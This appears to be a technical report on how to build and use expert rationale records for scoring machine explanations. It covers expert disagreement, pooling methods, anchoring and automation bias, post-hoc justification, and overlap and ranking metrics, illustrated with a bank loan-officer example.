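In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists diagnosed 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.70. For melanomas that hadn't yet invaded deeper tissue, kappa was only 0.43, and the panel was unanimous on just 10 of 73. A second opinion from a machine might be most welcome in these early cases.

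The intensive-care consultants agreed less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383, although they all saw the same six measurements. One put 10% of the patients in the most severe category, and another put 1.7%. Sylolypavan and colleagues list similar results from other fields: 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, 0.34 for pathologists classifying breast lesions, and 0.085 for clinical annotators identifying pneumonia from X-ray reports. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of studies of very early breast cancer, reports kappas from 0.23 to 0.78 for the features used in grading, mostly below 0.60.

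### The same decision for different reasons

Experts who agree on a decision can still disagree on the evidence for it. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners marked different numbers of minutiae even when they all concluded that two prints matched. About 12 examiners marked each crime-scene print in *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016), and half of the markups contained at least one minutia that nobody else had marked. Two examiners picked at random had a 65% chance of agreeing on whether a given spot was clear enough to read.

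An examiner's marks are still related to that examiner's decision. In the 2014 study, a model given only the number of matching minutiae an examiner had marked mispredicted that examiner's decision 6.0% of the time and a colleague's decision on the same prints 20.4% of the time. Without any marks, the error rate was 38% to 40%. The decision may partly influence the marks, because an examiner who sees no match has little reason to mark matching points. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prints, so agreement in ordinary casework is probably higher.

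Lawyers also differ in which facts they use to predict a court's decision. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two human-rights lawyers the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each of 76 alleged violations, the lawyers predicted the court's decision and highlighted the facts behind their prediction. Agreement between their highlights averaged a kappa of 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

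Some of this disagreement came from unclear questions. The right to a fair trial has many parts, and the lawyers weren't told which part the applicant had invoked. Their kappa was 0.150 on fair-trial allegations and 0.260 on the others. It was only 0.086 on allegations missing from the court's own database, which tends to leave out secondary allegations.

Xu and colleagues also report that agreement between the lawyers' highlights was higher when they predicted different outcomes (0.341) than when they predicted the same one (0.225). The lawyers suggested that they might have picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently, which is plausible. However, the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group, so the result needs checking. Even if it is wrong, two people can highlight the same sentence for different reasons.

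Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found clearer examples in written explanations. Annotators read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One pair was "The woman is preparing dinner in the kitchen" and "The woman is making dessert". Two annotators pointed out that the first sentence doesn't mention dessert, but one concluded that she might still be making it and the other that the second sentence was false.

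The researchers sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as pointing out missing information or using knowledge of the world. They then compared four annotators at a time in each of two datasets.

| How the four labelled a sentence pair | Share of explanation pairs with the same reasoning type, LiveNLI | The same, VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 62% | 76% |
| Three against one | 56% | 60% |
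| Two against two | 60% | 56% |
| Three different labels | 54% | 50% |

In LiveNLI, whose annotators were crowd workers, those who chose the same label agreed on the reasoning about as much as those who chose different labels. Annotators also had their own styles. One relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%.

Hong and colleagues found that annotators who reasoned alike usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often reasoned differently. The categories themselves partly explain the first result, because "neither" is nearly always the natural label when someone's explanation is that the text doesn't mention something.

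### Ways of combining rationales

A dataset usually needs one answer per case, so researchers pool the rationales. Suppose three officers refuse the same applicant:

- Officer A thinks the debts are too large for the applicant's income.
- Officer B thinks the income is fine but may not last, because the job is new.
- Officer C refuses because of missed payments.

| Fact | A | B | C | Majority vote | Union | Intersection | Average |
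|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | 0.67 |
| Debt | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 0.33 |
| New job | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 0.33 |
| Missed payments | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 0.33 |

A majority vote leaves only income, which anyone would read as "the income is too low". None of the officers gave that reason, and B said the income was fine. A machine explanation that named only income would get full marks, while one that reproduced C's reason exactly would get none.

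The union keeps every marked fact, even those marked carelessly, and presents four facts as if they formed one argument. The intersection is empty here, although all three officers had reasons. A graded average records how many officers chose each fact, but it gives the same 0.33 to a fact marked by accident and to one that only one officer noticed. It also loses the connection between debt and income.

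Keeping each officer's rationale separate avoids these problems. The bank could then report that an explanation matched C's rationale but not A's or B's. It could also compare the officers with one another to find the highest agreement an explanation could be expected to reach. However, several scores are harder to use than one, especially for ranking models.

Experts can also discuss cases until they agree. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), four legal experts labelled three pilot cases independently, met to resolve their disagreements and then revised the guidelines, partly by defining more precisely when a rationale "supports" a conclusion. This seems a good use of discussion, because the experts settle what the question means before anyone labels the main set of cases. Discussing every case is riskier, since people may defer to a senior colleague.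 Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers still disagree about how best to elicit and combine expert judgements. Whatever method a bank chooses, it should store each expert's original answers.

When the most senior expert has the last word, that person's threshold becomes the standard for the hardest cases. In the melanoma study, no diagnosis won a majority for 72 lesions, so the most experienced pathologist settled them. That pathologist, who diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, did so for 37 of the 72. The decisions may still all have been correct.

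Another option is to drop some experts before voting. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and another on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. They tested both on other patients, counting A as a prediction that the patient would leave intensive care alive within the hour and E as a prediction of death. The model trained on the selective vote scored 0.438, and the one trained on the full vote scored 0.254. The advantage was slight on one version of a later test that used several hours of data. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, not what would happen within an hour, so this is weak evidence about whose judgement was better. Selecting consultants this way could also remove the ones with the subtlest rules.

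### How pooling changes the scores

Much of the research on pooling uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal, with an alpha of 0.46. If most of the workers called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that justified that label. These weren't always the people who had labelled the post, so some may have justified a label they wouldn't have chosen. The researchers then averaged the highlights into a graded record they called "ground truth attention".

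In the August 2026 workshop paper *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li trained the same kind of model on HateXplain with five ways of pooling annotators' highlights. They scored the results on overlap between the words a model picks and the words annotators marked, and on ranking, meaning whether the model scores the marked words above the rest.

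| Pooling method used in training | Label accuracy | Overlap (Token F1) | Ranking (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.664 |
| Intersection | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.820 |
| Union | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.873 |
| Majority vote | 0.684 | 0.562 | 0.859 |
| Random switching between intersection, union and majority | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.872 |

Label accuracy barely changed, but the ranking score varied from 0.664 to 0.873. Tsukamoto and Li ran each method only once, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between averaging and the other methods is probably real.

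Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Disagreeing Rationales*, that softer rationales generally give better results. They compare hard rationales, which come from a majority vote, with soft ones, which keep graded values. They call the union, a random selection of words, and the whole text intermediate rationales. On HateXplain, their best ranking score (0.798) came from a model trained on soft rationales. But another such model, which used the original HateXplain method, scored 0.626, much like the averaging model in the workshop paper. So the training method matters at least as much as the pooling.

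Their second dataset supports the conclusion less well. It contains 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, labelled by two experts who agreed much more closely (alpha was 0.62 for rationales, against 0.49 in HateXplain). On this dataset, a model trained on hard rationales scored best on all three measures of agreement with human highlights, presumably because hard rationales lose less when the annotators agree.

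The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On HateXplain, a model trained on randomly selected words had the best score (0.557) on IoU-F1, another measure of overlap, but the worst ranking score of the five models of its type. Across the configurations tested, the correlation between IoU-F1 and the ranking score was 0.01. With only about ten configurations, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.6, but the result gives no reason to treat the two measures as interchangeable. On the Portuguese data, the correlation was 0.35.

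Most of the people in these three studies were crowd workers or trained annotators, so their levels of agreement don't apply to professionals. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that agreement between raters increased with relevant training. Professionals should also make fewer careless marks. The arithmetic of pooling still applies to them, as does the need to check reasons separately from decisions. The fingerprint examiners and human-rights lawyers disagreed about the evidence even though they were fully qualified.

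### Error to reduce or information to keep

Some researchers see disagreement mainly as error in the data. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined 597 HateXplain posts that its model had apparently misclassified. Two researchers with experience in the field judged 335 of the human labels (56%) to be problematic. For example, some posts labelled "normal" contained insults aimed at a group. They reviewed only posts on which the model and the label disagreed, so the figure doesn't cover errors that the model shared. But it suggests that a good deal of the disagreement in crowd data consists of mistakes.

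For fingerprints, Ulery and colleagues likewise recommend training and standardisation to make examiners' marks more consistent, but that may not be enough to make the marks correct. When the Chinese examiners used a standardised marking system, they marked more genuine minutiae but also more false ones.

Xu, Muscato, Hong and their colleagues regard much of the variation as information. The law allows more than one reading of the same facts, and people can reasonably disagree about what is offensive, sometimes with whole groups of annotators differing from one another. A single pooled answer would hide these differences. Sylolypavan and colleagues make a similar case for medicine. Two of their consultants followed rules that a model could reproduce well, yet models trained on their ratings agreed only weakly on new patients (kappa = 0.27). Such differences may reflect clinical judgement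 that is worth keeping.

Both positions are right about some disagreements, and having officers judge the same cases twice helps show which. If an officer's reasons differ from a colleague's no more than from the officer's own six months earlier, the bank has little evidence of a real difference of opinion. It can average out the variation or reduce it with better instructions. If each officer gives the same reasons both times and the two still differ, the bank should keep both rationales, unless repayment records show that one officer is wrong. Before averaging out a disagreement or keeping both rationales, the bank should check that the officers were answering the same question.

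## Biases that enter the expert record

Asking more loan officers averages out careless marks and personal quirks, but not an error that all the officers share. Suppose three officers, asked how much of a refusal rested on the applicant's debt, would say 20%, 30% and 40%. If they first see a model's explanation that puts debt at 60%, and each moves halfway towards it, they will say 40%, 45% and 50%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, so the officers now look more reliable. But their average has moved from 30% to 45%, and adding a hundred officers who reacted the same way would not bring it back to 30%.

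Measures of agreement compare officers only with one another, so they can't detect an error that shifts all the officers' judgments in the same direction. Such an error may raise the agreement scores.

### Who is asked

A reference standard from one group of annotators contains that group's habits. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* tested how much this matters, using 744 crowd workers in six groups defined by ethnicity (Black, Latino or White) and age (below 36 or above 37). The workers labelled customer reviews, film reviews and common-sense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their answers. To separate reasons from decisions, the researchers compared highlights only on the 522 texts that all six groups had labelled the same way.

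Even on these texts, the groups highlighted different words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, overlap between pairs of groups ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 for customer reviews, 0.52 to 0.64 for film reviews and 0.41 to 0.52 for common-sense questions. The highlights of young Black annotators matched those of other groups least (0.54 on average), and those of White annotators matched best (0.58).

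Group membership may explain only part of this. Each group supplied one annotation per text, so the data can't show whether two young Black annotators would have agreed with each other more than with an older White one.

The researchers then trained 16 language models on the same tasks and compared their feature attributions with each group's highlights. On both kinds of review, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except that on film reviews they matched young White annotators better than older White ones. With one of the two attribution methods, the average score was 0.29, and the average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. A model's score could therefore change by nearly a fifth depending on which group supplied the reference standard. Measuring agreement on labels would not have revealed this, because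 a model that predicted a group's labels well didn't necessarily match that group's reasons.

Replacing experts with cheaper substitutes can have a larger effect. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024) gave the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy and not on the law, while the reverse was true of the students. The two groups also gave different written reasons for their decisions. A record built from the students' answers would probably have looked more respectable, but it would have misrepresented how the judges decided.

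The obvious remedy, recruiting varied annotators and recording their backgrounds, is expensive because each extra group has to annotate every text. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* also had to exclude 185 of its 929 recruits, mostly because their reported ethnicity didn't match the recruitment platform's records. Many of these mismatches weren't errors, since people often identify with more than one group. A bank would probably care more about branch, training and years of experience. But a bank with a dozen loan officers can't fill many categories, and a detailed background could identify an officer.

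### What the annotator has already seen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. It may affect ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that researchers use to test saliency maps. A program extracted the labels for its 14 findings from radiologists' written reports. The collection also includes 984 boxes, drawn on 880 of the images, that show where a finding is. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, points out that a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the program's label.

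The radiologist was therefore answering "Where is the pneumonia?" rather than "What, if anything, is wrong here?" This matters because the extracted labels contain many errors. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from this collection and one other, in which the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points below the figure in the collections' documentation. A radiologist who expects pneumonia may box the most suspicious patch on an image they would otherwise have left unmarked. Because only one radiologist drew each box, disagreement between readers can't reveal the mistake. Qiu doesn't measure how much the keyword influenced the boxes, so anchoring is a risk here but hasn't been shown to have occurred.

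Experiments with other material show that the effect can be large. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five students with months of training analysed the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another checked it. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. This produced three answer keys for the same sentences.

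| Answer key | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by one person and checked by another | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser scored best against its own corrected output, but each also gained from an answer key based on the other parser's output. A bank could therefore inflate one model's score by judging it against reasons that officers had edited from another model's output.

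The remaining student, who didn't know where the analyses came from, preferred the version written from scratch in 57% to 64% of disagreements. This fell to 52% to 58% where both parsers had given the same answer. Some of the parser answers that students accepted were probably as good as the human ones.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show how anchoring can produce agreement. Five crowd workers assigned themes to each of 200 quotes from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccines. Without help, all five chose only 8% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When the form highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, all five chose 38%. Even when workers saw the suggestions only as a list of text, GPT-4's average overlap score against the workers' majority vote rose from 0.47 to 0.79. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided record and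 19 times in the assisted one. The suggestions didn't save time, although the workers who saw them also had to rate them.

Wrong suggestions attributed to AI can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When an AI system wrongly marked an aneurysm on a brain scan, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions, but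 the study had only 30 such readings per group. Both experiments measured decisions, so the effect on experts' reasons may differ.

### Writing before viewing, and blinding

An easy defence is to have experts answer before they see the model's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions immediately, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer.

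| | Saw the AI immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Agreement between radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the least disputed findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions from the start agreed more with one another than those who answered first, but were hardly more accurate. Answering first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. However, the radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing its suggestions, and rated it as less useful. This might be a drawback in a hospital, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but it is an advantage for a reference standard, which should record their own views.

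In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once without AI and once with it. In the AI session, the students ticked the features they could see and gave a diagnosis. They then saw the AI's prediction with a saliency map and could change their answer. Their first answers matched the dataset's labels 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI, so the later display doesn't seem to have affected those answers.

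After seeing the AI, the students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, judged by the same labels. Most of the gain came from 23 of the 50 images, which a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged too borderline to count as either healthy or diseased. On those images, 116 answers changed from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. On the other 27, scored against the panel's judgments, 61 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The AI had been trained on the same dataset's labels, so on the borderline images the students mostly learned that dataset's conventions. The design can't separate the effect of the saliency map from that of the prediction shown beside it.

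To avoid swaying the experts on the panel, the researchers blinded them to the dataset's labels, the AI's predictions, and one another's first ratings. The researchers also mixed in ten extra images, chosen to include more borderline cases, so that the panel wouldn't expect every knee to be clearly healthy or diseased.

The blinded panel's labels were still open to question. The members' independent ratings had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale, and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether the disease was present. Their grades were also higher on average than those in the dataset. Baltay and colleagues accept that the panel may have used a different threshold, so the comparison can't show which set of labels is closer to the truth. Blinding prevents an existing record from influencing experts, but they still bring the habits they learned in training.

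### Persuasion by drafted reasons

Language models write fluent explanations, and experts who review these drafts instead of writing their own may be swayed by them. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far model-written arguments can shift opinions. They took 100 everyday questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one, and used GPT-4o to generate arguments for and against every answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o generated one argument that a bedroom is plausible because it is private and quiet, and another that it is implausible because many people share their bedrooms. Neither argument adds any facts about the person.

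Crowd workers then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which raters saw no arguments.

| Answer rated | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, social situations | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Wrong, social situations | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
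| Correct, general common sense | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, general common sense | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by more than a point, and, surprisingly, arguments for them lowered the ratings too. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues that it is merely plausible. The earlier raters may also have been more generous, but that wouldn't affect the difference of 0.6 to 1.1 points between the "for" and "against" columns. Showing both arguments didn't restore the original ratings of the correct answers, so a draft that argues both sides isn't neutral either.

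Palta and colleagues tested only common-sense questions, and a loan officer knows more about lending than a crowd worker knows about a stranger's radio habits. But an officer reviewing a draft explanation could still approve the wrong reason, because the officer only has to find the draft plausible and most files contain several plausible reasons. An officer who refused an applicant because of missed payments may well approve "The applicant's debts are high for their income" without noticing that this wasn't the reason.

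There is some evidence of this problem among professionals. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports an experiment with judges in China in which delegating the writing of reasons reinforced the judges' biases. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model drafts the reasoning, and the judges revise it. The resulting opinions may be good law, but they would still be a poor record of how the judges reason.

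Drafts can also raise agreement for reasons that are hard to identify. *Closing the Loop* (2023) showed annotators ChatGPT's explanations of whether social media posts were sponsored. Agreement improved most among legal experts, whose alpha rose by 18.86%. The researchers found signs that annotators had shifted towards the model's predictions in only one subset of the data. The explanations may have helped annotators notice real evidence, persuaded them to accept the model's predictions, or both.

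Officers should therefore write their reasons before they see a draft, and the bank should keep that first version. Officers can then check the draft for reasons they forgot, and the bank can store those additions separately. This procedure loses most of the time that drafting was meant to save.

### Reasons given after the decision

Even experts who have not seen a draft may give reasons that are easy to defend or teach instead of the ones that led to their decision. A loan officer who disliked an applicant's manner can cite the applicant's debt as the reason for rejecting the loan, since a supervisor can check it. The officer may be hiding the real reason, or may not know it because introspection is limited.

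Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found this pattern among US federal judges. Each of the 32 judges spent 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly modified for the experiment. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the irrelevant facts. If a model had learned to imitate these decisions, an explanation that cited the precedent would have matched the judges' written reasons, while an accurate one would probably have cited the defendant.

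The bias doesn't always appear. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. But when bias does occur, judges seem able to justify the result. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges and found that those influenced by factors outside the law could use a range of legal techniques to rationalise their decisions.

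Asking for reasons first may reduce the bias, but it also changes the decision. In Liu's experiments, judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by an irrelevant stimulus, and a compulsory pause had a similar effect. According to Bar-Ilan University, *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) found that judges who had to justify their decisions in writing followed formal legal rules more closely and relied less on their own sense of fairness. A bank that wants a standard of good reasons could therefore ask for reasons first. The sample form asks for the decision first, so some of the reasons it collects will be justifications for a decision already made.

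To find such justifications, the bank can repeat Spamann and Klöhn's design by giving half its officers a file with one postcode and the other half the same file with another. If the two groups' decisions differ and nobody mentions postcode, the written reasons are incomplete. The test takes a lot of officers' time, because each officer should see only one version. The experiment with judges took about 29 hours of their time for a single case.

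### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it helps against | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Anchoring on labels, model output or colleagues' answers | Habits from shared training | Experts start from scratch, and may agree less |
| Writing before viewing | Anchoring on model output, persuasion by drafts | Justification after the fact | Drafts save little time, and experts rarely revise |
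| Varied recruitment | The habits of one group | Beliefs that the whole profession shares | Every group has to annotate every case |
| Recorded background | Hidden differences between groups | The differences themselves | Loss of privacy, and few experts per category |
| Outcome data | False beliefs about the domain | Misreported reasons | Long waits and missing outcomes |

Writing before viewing is the best place to start because it takes little effort and protects against two of the biases. Blinding experts to existing labels is also worthwhile when a program produced those labels, as in ChestX-ray14. Varied recruitment matters more when the experts all trained or work in one place, like the doctors at a single medical centre who all left out the same safety check.

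Outcome data are the only remedy in the table that doesn't rely on another person's opinion. If every officer believes that a recent move makes applicants risky, a blinded and varied panel of officers will say so too, but repayment records may show otherwise. The bank would have to lend to some of the applicants it normally refuses to get repayment records for them. Even then, the records couldn't show whether an officer who cited a recent move was influenced by it.

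Whichever remedies the bank chooses, it should record what each officer saw before answering. Researchers can account for the keyword in ChestX-ray14 only because the dataset's creators described how the radiologist drew the boxes.

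## Scoring a machine explanation against the expert record

Once a bank has recorded its officers' reasons, it can score the model's explanations against them. But the two rarely come in the same form. An officer marks some words in a file and leaves the rest, while a feature attribution gives every word a number. How someone chooses to convert one into the other can change the score as much as switching to a different explanation method.

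### Putting both records in the same form

Language models often split words into pieces. An attribution may give 0.11 to "pay" and 0.11 to "ments" where the officer marked "payments". The program can add the two scores, giving the word 0.22, or take the larger one, giving it 0.11. The mismatch is worse with images. The saliency maps that Qiu tested on chest X-rays had 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covered about 2% of the image, and a radiologist can outline a much smaller area.

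The program also needs a cutoff to turn the scores into a set of words. It might keep every word that scores above a fixed value, or the five highest-scoring words if the officer marked five.

Attributions usually have a sign as well as a size. Suppose two missed payments add 18 points to an applicant's estimated risk, debt adds 7, and many years at one address take off 9. A program that ignores the signs will rank the address above the debt, as if the address had counted against the applicant. If the officers marked only their reasons for refusing, the program should compare those reasons only with the scores that raised the estimated risk.

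### Overlap and ranking for text

The standard measures for text come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark whose seven datasets Chiang and Lee checked. Its tasks range from judging film reviews to finding the result of a clinical trial. Most of the measures already existed, including one from computer vision, but *ERASER* made them a common standard. DeYoung and colleagues didn't claim the measures were the best possible, and hoped others would improve on them.

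If M is the set of words the machine selects and H is the set the human marked, then

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that both the machine and the human marked, divided by the number that either marked. Precision is the share of the machine's words that the human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's words that the machine also marked. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

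The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no threshold. The program goes down the machine's ranking one word at a time, calculates precision and recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A common shortcut is to average the precision at each point where the program reaches a marked word.

Here is the ten-word note from the section on agreement between officers, with invented scores from a model.

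| | Missed | two | payments | last | year | owes | much | recently | changed | jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Model's score | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The officer marked five words, so the program keeps the model's top five: "missed", "payments", "jobs", "owes" and "much". Four of them match.

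- **IoU:** Six different words appear in at least one set, so IoU is 4/6 = 0.67.
- **Token F1:** Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80.
- **AUPRC:** The marked words come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th and 7th in the model's ranking. The average of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7 is 0.85.

These three numbers describe the same explanation, so a score of 0.80 means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. The score also depends on the threshold. F1 would be 0.50 if the program kept three words and 0.83 if it kept seven. Trying several thresholds and reporting only the best result makes the explanation look better than it is. The treatment of word pieces also affects the score. If the program gave "payments" 0.11 instead of 0.22, the word would drop to fourth place and the AUPRC would fall to 0.79.

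ERASER uses IoU more strictly, by comparing whole phrases. A phrase the model selects counts as a match if its IoU with a phrase the human marked is above 0.5, and an F1 score is then computed from the matches. The officer marked two phrases, "missed two payments" and "owes much". The model skipped "two", so "missed" and "payments" become separate phrases, each covering only a third of the officer's phrase. Of the model's four phrases, only "owes much" matches. Precision is therefore 1/4, recall is 1/2, and this version of F1, called IOU F1, is 0.33.

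These measures are still in use. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework that calculates token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC for eight attribution methods. In its test on film reviews, SHAP did best on these measures, but DeepLIFT did best overall on tests of faithfulness.

### When two explanations score the same

All these measures treat the marked words as interchangeable. The table applies three of them to "He's not too bad", the sentence from Sen and colleagues in which the annotator marked "not", "too" and "bad". Only the first of the two machine explanations keeps the negation.

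| Explanation | IoU | Token F1 | IOU F1, by phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "too", "bad" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |

When the annotator's phrase is "not too bad", IoU and token F1 give the same score to an explanation that selects "too bad" and one that selects "not" and "bad". ERASER's phrase-based measure separates them but scores the worse one, "too bad", higher. "Too bad" is an unbroken phrase that covers two-thirds of the annotator's phrase, so it counts as a match. "Not" and "bad" aren't adjacent, so the program compares each word separately with the whole phrase and rejects both.

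Weights from the annotator would help distinguish the two explanations. If "not" were worth 3 points, "bad" 2 and "too" 1, the explanation that picked out "not" and "bad" would recover five of the six points, while the one that picked out "bad" and "too" would recover three. Sen and colleagues suggest measures of this kind for people who use a model's output to make decisions.

### Images and tables

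For images, researchers often use the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point of a saliency map falls inside the region the expert marked. The hit rate is the share of images where it does. The test suits maps that peak in the right place but spread too far, but it ignores everything except the peak. In the ten-word note, the model's top word is "missed", which the officer marked, so the explanation would count as a hit whatever the other nine scores were.

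An online catalogue of evaluation measures hosted by DFKI, a German research centre, lists another common approach, which is to add up the attribution that falls on the marked features. In the note, those features receive 0.75 of the total. Unlike the pointing game, this measure gives a lower score to a model that puts much of its weight on unmarked features.

For the columns of a table, a natural choice is Spearman's rank correlation. If no two features are tied,

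ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's rank in the expert's list and its rank in the machine's. Suppose an officer ranks missed payments first, then debt, income, years at the address and postcode. The model puts postcode second and keeps the others in the same order. Postcode has moved three places and three other facts have moved one, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is 0.4.

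Rank correlation gives the top of the list no special weight. A model that swaps missed payments and debt scores 0.9, and so does one that swaps the officer's last two facts, although the bank would care much more about the first mistake. A high score is also more likely by chance when there are few features. With five, a random order has about a 4% chance of scoring 0.9 or more.

### Comparing rules

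Two rules can agree in the decisions they produce or in the conditions they use. Suppose the officer's rule is to refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, and the rule extracted from the model is to refuse anyone with two or more missed payments who also owes more than half a year's income.

To compare outputs, the bank runs both rules on 100 applicants. Eighty have fewer than two missed payments, so both rules accept them. Of the other 20, 17 have enough debt for both rules to refuse them. The rules therefore agree on 97 applicants. But they use two conditions between them and share only one, so their agreement in conditions is 0.5.

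How often two rules give the same output depends heavily on who the applicants are. If only five of the 20 had large debts, the same two rules would agree on 85 applicants instead of 97. A rule based on postcode might agree with the officer's rule on nearly everyone at one branch, because people in one district happened to miss more payments. The postcode rule would still share no condition with the officer's rule, and it could fail badly at another branch.

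Comparing conditions avoids this problem, but somebody must define a match, for example by deciding whether "debt above 50% of income" matches "debt above 45%". A program that compares the text of the rules would also miss that "debt above half of income" and "income below twice the debt" mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for decision trees by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other.

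A bank needs to compare outputs to learn whether a model would refuse the same people as its officers, and to compare conditions to learn whether the model's stated reasons resemble theirs. If the bank reported only agreement in outputs, the postcode rule would score very well even though its conditions differ from the officers'.

### What a random explanation would score

Even with a suitable measure, a score can only be interpreted against a baseline. Picking five words at random from the ten-word note would give an average F1 of 0.50. Ranking the words at random would give an average AUPRC of about 0.61, so the model's 0.85 is less impressive than it looks.

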